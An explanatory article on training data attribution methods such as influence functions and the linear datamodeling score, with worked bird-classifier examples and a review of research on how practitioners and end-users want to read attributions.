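# Training data attribution and its users: what is known about how people read and use it

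## What is training data attribution, and who would use it?

Training data attribution (TDA) methods explain a machine-learning model's behavior by identifying the training examples that shaped it. An image classifier learns from labeled photographs, and a chatbot learns from very large amounts of text. For a given output of the trained model, a TDA method scores each training example by how much it affected that output. The underlying mathematics comes from statistics of the 1970s and 1980s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to modern neural networks. *What is Training Data Attribution?*, a documentation page for the software toolkit Quanda, lists later uses, including debugging models, choosing training data and tracing facts to their sources.

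Suppose a classifier trained on 50,000 labelled photographs of birds misidentifies a tern on a beach as a gull. A training data attribution (TDA) explanation of this mistake would be a handful of the training photographs, perhaps terns mislabelled as gulls, or gulls standing on sand. Much of the research on TDA concerns how to find these photographs. Researchers have studied far less what people do when they see them.

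### The leave-one-out effect

The usual definition of "affected" is counterfactual: how would the model have behaved if the example had never been in the training set? Researchers measure the difference through the loss, the number that training pushes down, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the right answer. The leave-one-out effect of a training example *z* on one test case is then

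$$\text{effect of } z \;=\; L(\text{test case, after removing } z \text{ and retraining}) \;-\; L(\text{test case, before})$$

In *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) treat this quantity as the ground truth that TDA methods try to approximate.

For example, a classifier might correctly label a photo of a tern with a loss of 0.40. The most common loss for classifiers is the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label, so a loss of 0.40 means a probability of about 67% for "tern". If we remove training example A and retrain, the loss rises to 0.55, a probability of about 58%. The effect of A is 0.55 − 0.40 = +0.15, so A helped. If we instead remove only example B and retrain, the loss falls to 0.38. The effect of B is −0.02, so B hurt slightly.

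For the tern that the model classified as a gull, the meaning of a score's sign depends on which label the loss uses. If the loss uses the correct label, the examples with large negative scores may have caused the error, because the model would do better without them. One can also compute the loss against the label the model gave. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) does this for text models, so a positive score marks an example whose removal would make the model less confident in its prediction, right or wrong. A person reading a ranked list needs to know which convention produced it.

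*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, by Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), points out that computing the effect directly takes one retraining for every training example. If the bird classifier trains in an hour, 50,000 retrainings take more than five and a half years on one machine. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, by Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), describes a method called Datamodels that trains over 100,000 networks on different subsets of the data and fits a simple regression to the results. That is feasible for small networks, but the same paper estimates that a leading language model's training set has roughly 100 billion examples, and retraining such a model once for each example is impractical.

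### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from the one model that already exists. In place of deleting an example, imagine turning its weight in the training down by a tiny amount. Calculus gives the direction in which the model's parameters would drift, and what that drift would do to the loss on the test case. Scaling the tiny change up to a full removal gives

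$$\text{effect of } z \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\; \nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

where *n* is the number of training examples. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

The gradient of the training example, ∇L(z), lists for every parameter how the loss on that example would change if that parameter changed slightly. A larger gradient means that training on the example changes the model more. The gradient is typically near zero for an example that the model already fits almost perfectly, and large for a mislabelled or odd one.

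The Hessian, H, describes how steeply the average training loss curves upward as the parameters move away from their trained values. Koh and Liang describe its inverse as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. The more that moving the parameters in some direction would worsen the fit to the other examples, the less removing one example shifts the model in that direction.

The test gradient, ∇L(z_test), then converts the shift in the parameters into a change in the loss on the tern photo. If the two gradients point the same way after the adjustment for resistance, removing the training example raises that loss, so the example had helped.

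In a toy model with a single parameter and ten training examples, a training gradient of 2, a test gradient of 3 and a Hessian of 4 give an influence estimate of 3 × ¼ × 2 ÷ 10 = 0.15. If moving the parameter raised the loss on the other examples ten times as much, giving a Hessian of 40, the estimate would drop to 0.015.

The sign of this formula also differs between papers. Koh and Liang's version has a minus sign because it describes raising an example's weight, while *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for removing an example, as above. Many papers leave out the factor 1/*n*, which is the same for every example and does not change the ranking.

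The estimate takes much less computation than retraining, but it can still require a lot of computation and storage. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang never write it out and compute only its product with the gradient they need. A large language model also requires computing a gradient for every training sequence, which Cheng and colleagues estimate takes about as much computation as the original training run. They propose compressing each gradient to about 16,000 numbers and storing it. For 60 billion sequences, this takes roughly a petabyte of storage, after which each new query needs only one new gradient and a search.

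Koh and Liang checked the estimates against actual retraining. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. For a small neural network that had not converged, they still correlated at 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples, but that network had only 2,616 parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the formula assumes the model is at a true minimum of its loss, which neural networks seldom reach. Scores for single documents can also be unstable, so Riedl (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, adds them up over 576 combinations of topic and format. Attributing an output to a set of examples taken together is called group attribution. Below, an influential example is a training example with a high attribution score for the output in question.

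### Other explanations of the same mistake

A developer could also use several other kinds of explanation to learn why the model labeled the tern a gull, and people often confuse these with TDA.

Feature attribution scores parts of the input. For the tern, the result would usually be a heat map over the photo, with the sand bright and the bird's forked tail dark. This suggests that the classifier used the background, without showing which training examples led it to do so. TDA might identify those examples, the photos of gulls on sand, but it does not show which pixels mattered, so the two explanations complement each other reasonably well.

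Nearest-neighbour examples are harder to distinguish from TDA, because both appear on screen as a row of training photographs next to the test photo. A nearest-neighbour method picks photos that resemble the tern, either in raw pixels or in the model's internal representation of the image, and doesn't measure whether they caused the model's output. Koh and Liang showed how much resemblance and influence can differ by training two classifiers to tell dogs from fish, with 900 images of each. In the simpler one, influence faded with distance in pixels, nearby fish mostly helped the model to recognise a test fish, and nearby dogs mostly hurt. In the other, built on a deep network called Inception, some of the most helpful training images for recognising the fish were photos of dogs. Under the influence formula, an almost identical tern that the model already fits well may have almost no influence,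 while a strange photo of another species may have a lot.

The literature uses the term "training data attribution" (TDA) loosely. Both Quanda and Cheng and colleagues count similarity methods as a branch of TDA, although Cheng and colleagues warn that removing a similar example need not change the output much. In *AI-tribution*, Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues (2026) apply the term to a tool that shows users of a music generator the training songs most similar to what it has just produced. Songs chosen this way are nearest-neighbour examples, whatever the tool is called. "Example-based explanation" covers any explanation that shows cases from the data, so it is the safe term when the distinction doesn't matter.

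Another approach is to describe the training set as a whole. The documentation might describe 50,000 photographs from a website for amateur birdwatchers, labelled by volunteers, with twelve times as many gulls as terns. That imbalance partly explains the mistake. But the description would be the same for every submitted photo, and it doesn't single out any training example. Data-centric explanations are those that refer to the training data at any level, so they include both such descriptions and example-based explanations from the training set.

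Finally, suppose that the birdwatcher asks a chatbot how to tell a tern from a gull, and the chatbot searches the web and cites a field guide. The field guide was part of the chatbot's input when it answered, but may never have been in its training data. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call a source that supports an answer corroborative and a training source that helped to cause it contributive, and complain that researchers call both "attribution". The difference matters most when the answer is wrong. A search for corroborating sources can expose a false claim about terns, but it gives a developer little help in repairing the model. An influential training document might help with the repair, even though it can be useless as evidence about terns. Occasionally one document is both corroborative and contributive,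 as in Worledge and colleagues' example of memorisation, where a training text matches the output exactly and also strongly influenced it.

### Who would read an attribution

Developers who build, debug or maintain a model want to know which data to fix. Koh and Liang illustrate this with a model that predicts whether a diabetic patient will return to hospital. From a training set of about 20,000 patients, they removed 20 of the 24 children, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. The cause was not clear from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child. It was clear from the influence scores for one misjudged child, where the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next example. The same paper used influence to choose which e-mails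 in a spam dataset to check for wrong labels. This worked better than checking e-mails at random or checking those with the highest loss, although the person doing the checking was simulated.

Developers of language models have a newer version of this problem. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models on datasets in which half the samples were bad, such as harmful medical advice or insecure code. They then scored the samples for their contribution to the resulting misbehaviour. Retraining without the highest-scoring samples reduced the misbehaviour substantially. What developers ask for is less clear than these demonstrations suggest, and the main evidence is the interviews by Nguyen and colleagues.

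An end-user works with a finished model they had no part in building, such as a doctor using a diagnostic tool or the volunteer logging seabirds. End-users cannot relabel data, and they have to decide, often in a hurry, whether to accept a particular output. One doctor whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed in 2023 wanted to see similar cases to help with this decision, which is closer to asking for nearest neighbours than for influential examples.

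An auditor checks a model on behalf of a regulator or the public, and would ask whether its behaviour depends on data it shouldn't. Cheng and colleagues suggest that TDA could let auditors start from a troubling output and trace it back to the training data, instead of reading the entire dataset. This assumes that the company gives them access.

Authors of the data, such as novelists, photographers and newspapers, want to know whether a model used their work and on what terms. *Who Owns the Output?* (2025) describes the main practical use of attribution here as identifying which works are in a training set and whether they are licensed, free to use, or withdrawn by an opt-out. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, distinguish three tests an author might care about: whether an output resembles the work, whether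 the work causally influenced the model, and whether the developer used the work at all. A complete list of the training data would answer the third without influence scores. A novelist who wants payment in proportion to influence needs the causal test, while an academic may be content with a citation.

For images, the causal test may often find no source in the training data. MIT's *When AI art has no author* describes an image generator built by Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT, who can delete a contributor's influence from it exactly, without retraining. In one demonstration they trained on public-domain art by 744 artists and regenerated a picture as if each artist in turn had been absent. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) reports their main result, that most images from models with large training sets cannot be traced back to the data. This is awkward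 for authors because leaving out any single work can have almost no effect on a picture, even though the model depends on the works taken together.

Developers are also the only readers in this group who can count on seeing the training data. Commercial chatbot companies do not disclose theirs, according to Wührl and colleagues, so outsiders depend on what the companies choose to show.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

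Experiments on explanations tend to measure either trust or reliance. Trust is a person's attitude toward a system, and researchers usually measure it with a rating scale. Reliance is the person's behaviour, meaning whether they accept the system's output or overrule it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines the terms in much the same way, with trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. A person can rely on a system without trusting it. For example, a nurse may distrust a tool but follow it because hospital policy requires it.

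Because a model's output may be wrong, appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. If a bird classifier labels 100 photos and gets 80 right, a volunteer who accepts every label relies on it appropriately in 80 cases and over-relies in 20. A second volunteer accepts 76 of the right labels and 4 of the wrong ones. Her reliance is appropriate in 92 cases, because she also rejects 16 wrong labels. The other eight are four cases of over-reliance and four of under-reliance.

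An experimenter can also mistake agreement with the model for reliance on it. Someone who would have called the bird a gull without help is not relying on the classifier when they agree with it. Many experiments therefore ask for a judgement, show the model's output, and ask again. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, and 20 of them used a procedure with more than one step.

The risk with TDA is that a row of convincing photographs makes people more willing to accept every label, including the 20 wrong ones. Trust ratings and acceptance rates would rise, while the volunteers' records would stay the same or get worse. Other attempts to improve appropriate reliance have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis classed the effect of the interventions they reviewed as positive in seven studies, negative in five, and absent or not explicit in six.

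## Why has research favoured methods over users?

### How large the gap is

In 2023 Nguyen and colleagues wrote that researchers had underexplored the human side of TDA, and had recently either looked for more accurate approximations of the leave-one-out effect that took less compute or applied TDA to tasks such as cleaning labels. In 2024 Nguyen and colleagues added that they knew of no TDA work that had involved actual users to find out what they needed. This claim is only about users' needs, and experiments that show people training examples do exist, though many used nearest-neighbour examples.

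The 2024 paper compares TDA with feature attribution, where research moved from methods to benchmarks to users. In 2013 researchers introduced saliency maps, a kind of heat map, and offered 15 pictures as evidence that the maps explain a model's behaviour. Around 2017 others began to propose standard tests. By 2019 critics were drawing on social science to argue that explanation is a social process, and in 2020 the work that followed became known as human-centred explainable AI. Nguyen and colleagues think that TDA, which reached deep learning in 2017, is repeating the early part of this history.

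Published counts give more evidence of a move to benchmarks than of a move to users. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. The share with a quantitative test rose slightly over the years, while the share with a user study stayed at around 20%. Over the whole period, about 69 papers (22%) included a user study, and only about 16 of those tested with domain experts.

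*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) counted 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% presented a new method and 11% included a user study. A language model read the papers, and its answers agreed with the researchers' in 88% of a sample of only 25. The two reviews cover different venues, so the lower figure doesn't prove a decline, but neither review shows any growth in user studies.

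Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a librarian's help, they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of academic literature. Only 253 had a title or abstract that suggested a test with people. The team read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, included some kind of human evaluation.

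That is probably an undercount, because the search looked for "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study". It would miss an abstract that mentions only a "user study". *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a 2025 survey of one part of the field, covers 121 user studies, nearly as many as Suh and colleagues found in the whole field. The 18,254 papers also include some that use explanations for scientific discovery, where Suh and colleagues accept that a wider test with readers may be unnecessary. They answer that even a tenfold undercount would put the share at only 7%. For papers that propose a method, 10 to 20% is a better estimate, and some of those tests are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many asked little more than whether the explanation seemed explainable.

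None of these counts covers TDA separately. Data attribution was the topic of 2% of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues counted, or about 12, so at the average rate one of them would contain a user study. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an overview by researchers at ten universities, is more telling. Its three headings for ways of evaluating a TDA method are how well it predicts the result of retraining, how useful it is in downstream tasks, and how much computation it needs. The survey has no heading for tests with readers.

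### How researchers test attribution methods

The most direct test is the one Koh and Liang used, which compares the scores with actual retraining. Because single removals have tiny and noisy effects, many researchers now use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which works with large subsets of the training data. They draw *M* random subsets, train a new model on each, and record how well each model does on one test case. They also add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset, which gives a prediction of how well that model should do. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two lists:

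$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(S_1),\dots,f(S_M)\big\},\ \Big\{\sum_{z\in S_1}\tau(z),\dots,\sum_{z\in S_M}\tau(z)\Big\}\Big)$$

Here *f(S)* is the performance on the test case of the model trained on subset *S*, τ(*z*) is the attribution score of example *z* (positive if the example helps), and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. Suppose the scores predict that four subsets will rank A, B, C, D from best to worst, but the retrained models rank A, C, B, D. The correlation is 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. In practice researchers use many more subsets. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) used 100 subsets and a language model with half a billion parameters, and averaged the correlation over all the test cases.

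A high LDS is useful to a developer who wants to know what would happen if she trained on half the data. It is less useful for judging a row of five photographs, because it relies on a sum over every example in the subset, and a method could get the top five wrong and still score well. *LoRIF* (2026) describes the "tail patch" test, which uses only the top of the list. It gives the finished model one more training step on the highest-scoring examples and measures how much more probable the text in question becomes. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) explains the brittleness test, which counts how many of the most influential examples researchers must remove before a prediction flips. Both tests come closer to what a reader would see, but they measure how the examples affect the model, and a person looking at the same examples may still draw the wrong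 conclusion or none.

A common practical test of attribution methods is whether they can find mislabelled examples. *dattri* (2024), which presents a software library for data attribution, describes the procedure. The experimenter flips some of the training labels, and the method ranks the examples by self-influence, which is each example's influence on the model's loss on that same example. The stated purpose is to decide which examples humans should inspect first. As in Koh and Liang's test on spam, however, no human does the checking, and the result assumes a checker who never makes a mistake. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 bird photographs have wrong labels, and the 5,000 highest-scoring photographs include 4,000 of them. A volunteer who recognises a wrong label three times out of four would fix 3,000, and might also change some correct labels to wrong ones.

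Data selection and filtering don't need a person to check the results. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for language models with three tasks. In the first, the method picks training data, a model trains on it, and the method is scored by the model's results on standard tests. The second hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and checks whether the method ranks the unsafe ones highest. The third asks for the training texts that support a given fact. When the harmless data included polite refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style, the attribution methods did much worse at filtering. A developer reading the ranked list might tell a refusal from a toxic reply at a glance, or might delete both, and the benchmark can't distinguish between these outcomes.

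Most tests also leave out how the few examples shown to the reader are chosen from the ranking. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested this step by itself. They measured how closely a weighted mix of the chosen examples' gradients could reproduce the gradient of the output they wanted to explain. Common strategies, such as showing the examples with the highest scores, often did worse than choosing at random. The highest scores tend to go to outliers that influence many outputs, and to examples that repeat one another. So a method could pass every retraining test and still show readers uninformative examples. Schoenegger and Roth's measure doesn't involve readers either, and they leave user studies to others.

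Authors sometimes inspect the training examples their methods identify. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) reports that the most helpful training images for a photo of a samosa were other samosas, triangular and golden-brown, while the harmful ones included gyoza and apple pie. These results make sense to someone who knows how influence functions work and expects them to succeed, but they are weak evidence about how anyone else would interpret the examples.

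### Why so few tests involve readers

The need for compute is the best-documented influence on what TDA researchers chose to work on. Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe a first wave of papers that made influence functions faster, and a second, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, that extended TDA to models with billions of parameters. Evaluation also takes a lot of compute. Jiao and colleagues note that even the LDS requires hundreds of retrainings, which makes it impractical for larger models. But nobody has shown that this work displaced user studies, and compute does not explain well why there are so few for small models. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, computed real attributions for a bird classifier and a credit-scoring model to show to developers in their survey.

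Benchmarks may have done more to steer research towards methods. A researcher with a new method can submit it to the DATE-LM leaderboard without recruiting, paying or interviewing anyone. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slow and expensive, but call this anecdotal. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 35% had evaluated explanations with quantitative metrics and 12% with user studies, which fits the suggestion. Easy benchmarks plausibly draw effort away from harder tests, but this is still an inference.

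Secrecy about training data is another inferred cause, though it explains only part of the gap. It keeps outsiders from running TDA on commercial chatbots, but experimenters could always have used small classifiers trained on public images, and some language models have open training data. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), for example, describes a tool that searches Dolma, the training corpus of the model OLMo.

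There is better evidence that a lack of ready-made tools keeps practitioners from using TDA. The practitioners Nguyen and colleagues interviewed used explanation tools that worked out of the box, such as the feature-attribution library SHAP. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 53% had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47% because it was popular, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. It is less clear whether the lack of tools also held back user studies. Researchers have had the TDA package dattri since at least 2024, and Quanda is another, so this explanation is getting weaker.

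Nguyen and colleagues had difficulty recruiting experts for their interviews. They wanted people who worked with machine learning in high-risk fields such as health care, and ended up approaching their own contacts one by one to find ten. Suh and colleagues noticed papers that had tested with only two or three domain experts. Recruiting experts is still possible. Among the user studies of interactive information systems, 57 reported how well the participants knew the subject, and 35 of those used domain experts. Some TDA readers, such as amateur birdwatchers, are also much easier to find than radiologists.

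The remaining cause is a division of labour between fields. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are more common in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, than at machine-learning conferences. As a result, it seems that the researchers who ran user experiments mostly tested nearest-neighbour examples, which are easy to produce, while those who could compute influence ran none. No one has counted papers in a way that would confirm this. ELIA, a tool built for users, shows how it can happen. Its "Influence Tracing" feature converts the user's prompt into a list of numbers and retrieves the documents in Dolma with the most similar numbers. An experiment with this feature would produce evidence about nearest-neighbour examples, even though the feature is named after influence.

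Cost and secrecy therefore explain much of why there are few user studies of TDA on large language models, but not why there are so few on small classifiers. The most likely causes there are professional incentives and the split between fields, which are also the least documented.

### Should the methods come first?

One argument for working on methods first is that a score must be correct before anyone is asked to read it. If the attributions are wrong, an experiment measures how people react to noise. There is good reason to worry about this, because Deng and colleagues list several known faults of influence functions in deep networks, including that the results depend on model size and training settings.

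Sindlinger and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations on the pretraining data of language models assumed that high-scoring examples had the relevant properties. To check this, they removed every sentence containing a certain grammatical construction or fact from the training text, and tested whether a model trained on the rest failed to learn it. They then tested whether influence functions, applied to a model trained on the full text, picked out the removed sentences. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average but often lacked the property. Earlier work they cite, on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, found a document supporting the fact among the 500 highest-scoring documents in only 30 to 55% of cases. A reader who sees only the top five would often see no support for the fact.

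In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the correctness of feature attributions matters to readers. They showed 200 people graphs of a quantity over time, each with a heat map meant to mark the part that a simulated AI had used to classify it. The heat map overlapped with the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, the participants had to predict the AI's decisions in 20 more. They did worse at 70% than at 100%, which supports the case for favouring methods. But they did no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect heat maps, only some of the participants predicted well above chance. No one has tested whether the same is true of TDA, but if it is, making a fairly good method slightly more accurate may do little for its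 readers.

The experiment also weakens the case for waiting for accurate methods before studying users. Baer and colleagues did not need an accurate explanation method, because they constructed explanations of known accuracy. TDA researchers could do something similar with a small classifier by retraining it without each example in turn, which would show each example's actual effect, apart from random variation between training runs.

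Another defence is that many uses of TDA have no human reader. A developer who filters training data wants a better model, and she can measure that directly, so a user study would add little. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging TDA by whether it improves such decisions when given the same total resources as simpler methods. It discusses an attempt to make a small language model less toxic. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores cut toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half cut it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. Acting on particular tokens (words or parts of words) during training instead reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

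Reaching that result still took some reading, however, because someone had to work out that the document scores had mixed up common function words, odd tokens in harmless text, and genuinely toxic passages. Matlin and colleagues hold that the distinctive value of attribution is explanation, and warn that a pattern which makes sense to a person may not be the real reason for a score. The results from DATE-LM also support their view of attribution's value. In some tasks, simple methods that don't use attribution, such as a language model acting as a classifier, matched or beat the attribution methods. In those tasks, the main remaining reason to compute influence is to help someone understand the model, which depends on how that person reads the results.

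Moshkovitz and colleagues consider a more general defence, that deep learning also advanced by trial and error long before there was a theory of it. They reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress in predictive accuracy, and that explainability has none. TDA has clearer measures than most of the field, since the leave-one-out effect is a definite target and the LDS measures how well a method predicts the effect of changing the training set. But there is no evidence yet that methods with a higher LDS leave readers better informed.

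The strongest reply to the defence is that "correct" has no meaning until someone decides what to compute, and that decision already assumes a user. The leave-one-out effect measures what changes when an example is deleted. Nguyen and colleagues (2024) point out that developers also correct labels, give examples more weight, or collect new data. In medicine, where data are scarce, correcting an example is often better than deleting it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) applies the same distinction to fine-tuning language models. For the same influential examples, it compares changing their weight with rewriting their target responses.

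The influence formula shows that the choice can change which example comes first. Deleting an example and giving it more weight differ only in the sign of the formula, so they produce the same ranking in reverse. Correcting a label is different, because it removes the example with its old label and adds it back with the new one:

$$\text{effect of relabelling} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\;\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\,\big[\nabla L(z_{\text{old label}})-\nabla L(z_{\text{new label}})\big]$$

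A hypothetical one-parameter classifier has ten training examples and a Hessian of 4. It mistakes a tern for a gull in a test photo, where the loss gradient is −3. Two training photos, A and B, are labelled "gull". A's gradient is 2 with that label and would be −2 with the label "tern". B's gradients are 2.4 and −0.6. Deleting A would lower the loss on the test photo by 0.15 and deleting B would lower it by 0.18, so a developer who plans to delete photos should see B first. Relabelling A would lower the loss by 0.30 and relabelling B by 0.225, so a developer who plans to correct labels should see A first. Both rankings are correct, but a method would score well on a deletion benchmark only if it produced the first.

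An end-user, such as the volunteer logging seabirds, cannot make any of these changes. A more accurate estimate of the leave-one-out effect may not help her decide whether to accept the label "gull".

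## What do practitioners want from attributions?

Nguyen and colleagues asked practitioners this question in two stages. In 2023 they interviewed ten people who used or built machine-learning systems at work. In 2024 they gave 31 developers a mock debugging tool and asked how they would set it up. Both samples are small, but they provide the most direct evidence of what people would want from TDA.

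### The 2023 interviews

Between June and September 2023, Nguyen and colleagues interviewed each of the ten for 30 to 60 minutes. They looked for people in fields that the European Union's AI Act treats as high-risk, where they expected explanations to matter most. Six were developers, three in health care and one each in autonomous vehicles, telecommunications and automated computer vision. The four end-users were a doctor who used a diagnostic tool, two people in human resources who used chatbots, and someone in health care who used a chatbot and clustering software. None of the ten knew of TDA, so the interviewers had to introduce the idea, and the opinions they collected are reactions to a description rather than a tool.

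The end-users' main difficulty was knowing when to trust the system. One of the human-resources workers asked a chatbot about unfamiliar subjects and so could not judge its answers. The doctor had used heat maps on medical images, but a highlighted region at the base of the lungs did not explain why the tool had diagnosed a collapsed area of lung rather than, say, fluid around the lung. The doctor was also short of time, and said that looking into the training data would be interesting but "a luxury", and that a back-and-forth exchange with the system was "absolutely unrealistic".

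After hearing about TDA, the three chatbot users said they would like to see training examples that added information to an answer or helped them ask better questions. The doctor wanted similar cases. An influence score does not directly identify any of these. A corroborating source would provide the extra information, and an example of a well-phrased question would be useful whether or not it had affected the model.

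The developers described their job as largely looking after data. They mostly used standard model designs and traced most faults to the data. All six had trouble with missing data or labels. Two mentioned wrong labels, two mentioned differences between the training data and the data the model was later used on, and two mentioned wrong formats, such as dates that software had read as whole numbers.

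Six developers are too few to show how common each fault is, but the faults they listed differ from the ones TDA researchers work with. Finding wrong labels is a standard benchmark for TDA methods, while evaluations rarely cover missing data, the only complaint all six shared. Missing data is also a harder problem for TDA because a method can rank only examples that are in the training set, which may include a loan record with blank fields but not photographs of terns on sand if none were collected.

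The developers had different ideas about which training examples would be worth seeing. They mentioned mislabelled examples, examples unlike the rest of the data, and examples close to or far from the boundary between two classes. One health-care developer doubted that any single example from a large dataset would be informative and wanted to know about whole collections of data. Two developers said explanations helped them present a model to their business only if the model already performed well.

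Developers also depend on other people to recognise mistakes. The one in telecommunications said, "I cannot know if the model is doing the correct thing", and relied on colleagues in the business to judge. Similarly, if TDA showed someone debugging the bird classifier a photograph labelled "gull" and she could not tell a gull from a tern, she would need a birdwatcher to check the label, even if the ranking were perfect. The developer in autonomous vehicles pointed out that training the same model on the same data several times can give different results. A fault that disappears after someone cleans the data may therefore have disappeared by chance.

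### The 2024 survey

Nguyen and colleagues used the developers' answers to define three design choices for a TDA tool, then surveyed other developers on those choices from June to August 2024. Each participant imagined working for two companies, one with an app that identifies birds and one with a model that recommends whether to approve loans. In each scenario, the tool showed a test case that the model had got wrong next to relevant training examples. Participants could change three settings, and submitted the combination they found most useful for understanding the error.

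The action setting determines how the tool judges a training example's relevance, which can be by the effect of removing it, changing its label, or giving it ten times its normal weight. Interviewees had often dealt with faults by collecting more data. The researchers could not predict what data each person would add, so they used extra weight as a substitute.

The metric setting determined whether the tool measured the change in the model's output by the loss, the probability of the correct label, or the probability of the label the model had given. The last setting was the number of training examples shown, from one to ten. The classic leave-one-out effect corresponds to choosing removal, loss and a single example.

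Nguyen and colleagues took their examples from real models. They trained an image classifier on 300 photographs of ten kinds of bird, and a simple statistical model on records of German loan applicants. They changed each training example in turn, retrained the model, and kept the examples with a statistically significant effect on the error. For groups of examples, they retrained again and displayed the combined effect. Participants therefore saw measured effects, without the errors that an approximation such as influence functions would add. The models classified only 57% of the test birds and 68% of the test loans correctly, which left plenty of errors to investigate.

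The 31 participants made 61 choices over the two tasks:

| Setting | Option | Birds | Loans | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Remove | 33% | 42% | 38% |
| | Relabel | 30% | 16% | 23% |
| | Give more weight | 37% | 42% | 39% |
| Metric | Loss | 60% | 35% | 48% |
| | Probability of the correct label | 30% | 23% | 26% |
| | Probability of the model's label | 10% | 42% | 26% |
| Number of examples | One or two | 0% | 0% | 0% |
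| | Three to nine | 33% | 39% | 36% |
| | Ten | 67% | 61% | 64% |

Nguyen and colleagues found no statistically significant preference for any action or metric, but a clear preference for ten examples. Nobody asked for only one example, which ruled out the classic leave-one-out setting. Eleven choices combined removal and loss, as leave-one-out does, but with a group of examples.

The participants' written comments help explain the spread of actions. People started with a hypothesis about the error and chose an action that fitted it. Those who suspected wrong labels wanted to remove or correct examples, those who thought the photographs of a species were too alike wanted new or artificially varied ones, and those who suspected class imbalance wanted to reweight the data. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a TDA tool should let its users change what it computes. The comments support this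 better than the percentages do, because a small survey can easily miss a real preference. If half of all developers favoured one action and a quarter favoured each of the others, a standard test on 30 choices would fail to detect the difference more than half the time.

### Problems with the metric result

The three metric options overlap, which makes the lack of a preference among them less informative. Both models use the logarithmic loss described earlier, so the loss can be calculated from the probability of the correct label, and vice versa. The loan task has only two labels, so the probability of the wrong label is one minus the probability of the correct one.

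For example, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.40 to "approve" for an applicant it should have approved. The probability of "reject" is then 0.60, and the loss is 0.92. If removing one training record raises the probability of "approve" to 0.45, the probability of "reject" falls to 0.55 and the loss to 0.80. All three metrics would rank the training records the same way, apart from small differences due to averaging over several versions of the model. The participants were choosing a unit of measurement, and some said probabilities were easier to understand than the loss. A tool could compute one quantity and display it in whichever form the developer prefers.

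The bird task is different, because a change can move probability from the wrong species to a third one. Here the published percentages do suggest a preference. They correspond to 18 choices for the loss, nine for the probability of the correct species and three for the probability of the species the model named. An even split would be ten each, so the usual chi-squared statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(18-10)^2}{10}+\frac{(9-10)^2}{10}+\frac{(3-10)^2}{10} = 11.4$$

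If developers had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. Multiplying by nine, to correct for testing three settings on each task and on both together, gives 3%, still below the usual threshold of 5%. Nguyen and colleagues report a corrected value of 100% for every metric, which seems too cautious. In 27 of the 30 choices, the participant picked a metric that depends only on the probability of the correct species. This is fairly strong evidence that people debugging a classifier with many classes want to know what would make it correct more than what would make it less confident in its wrong answer.

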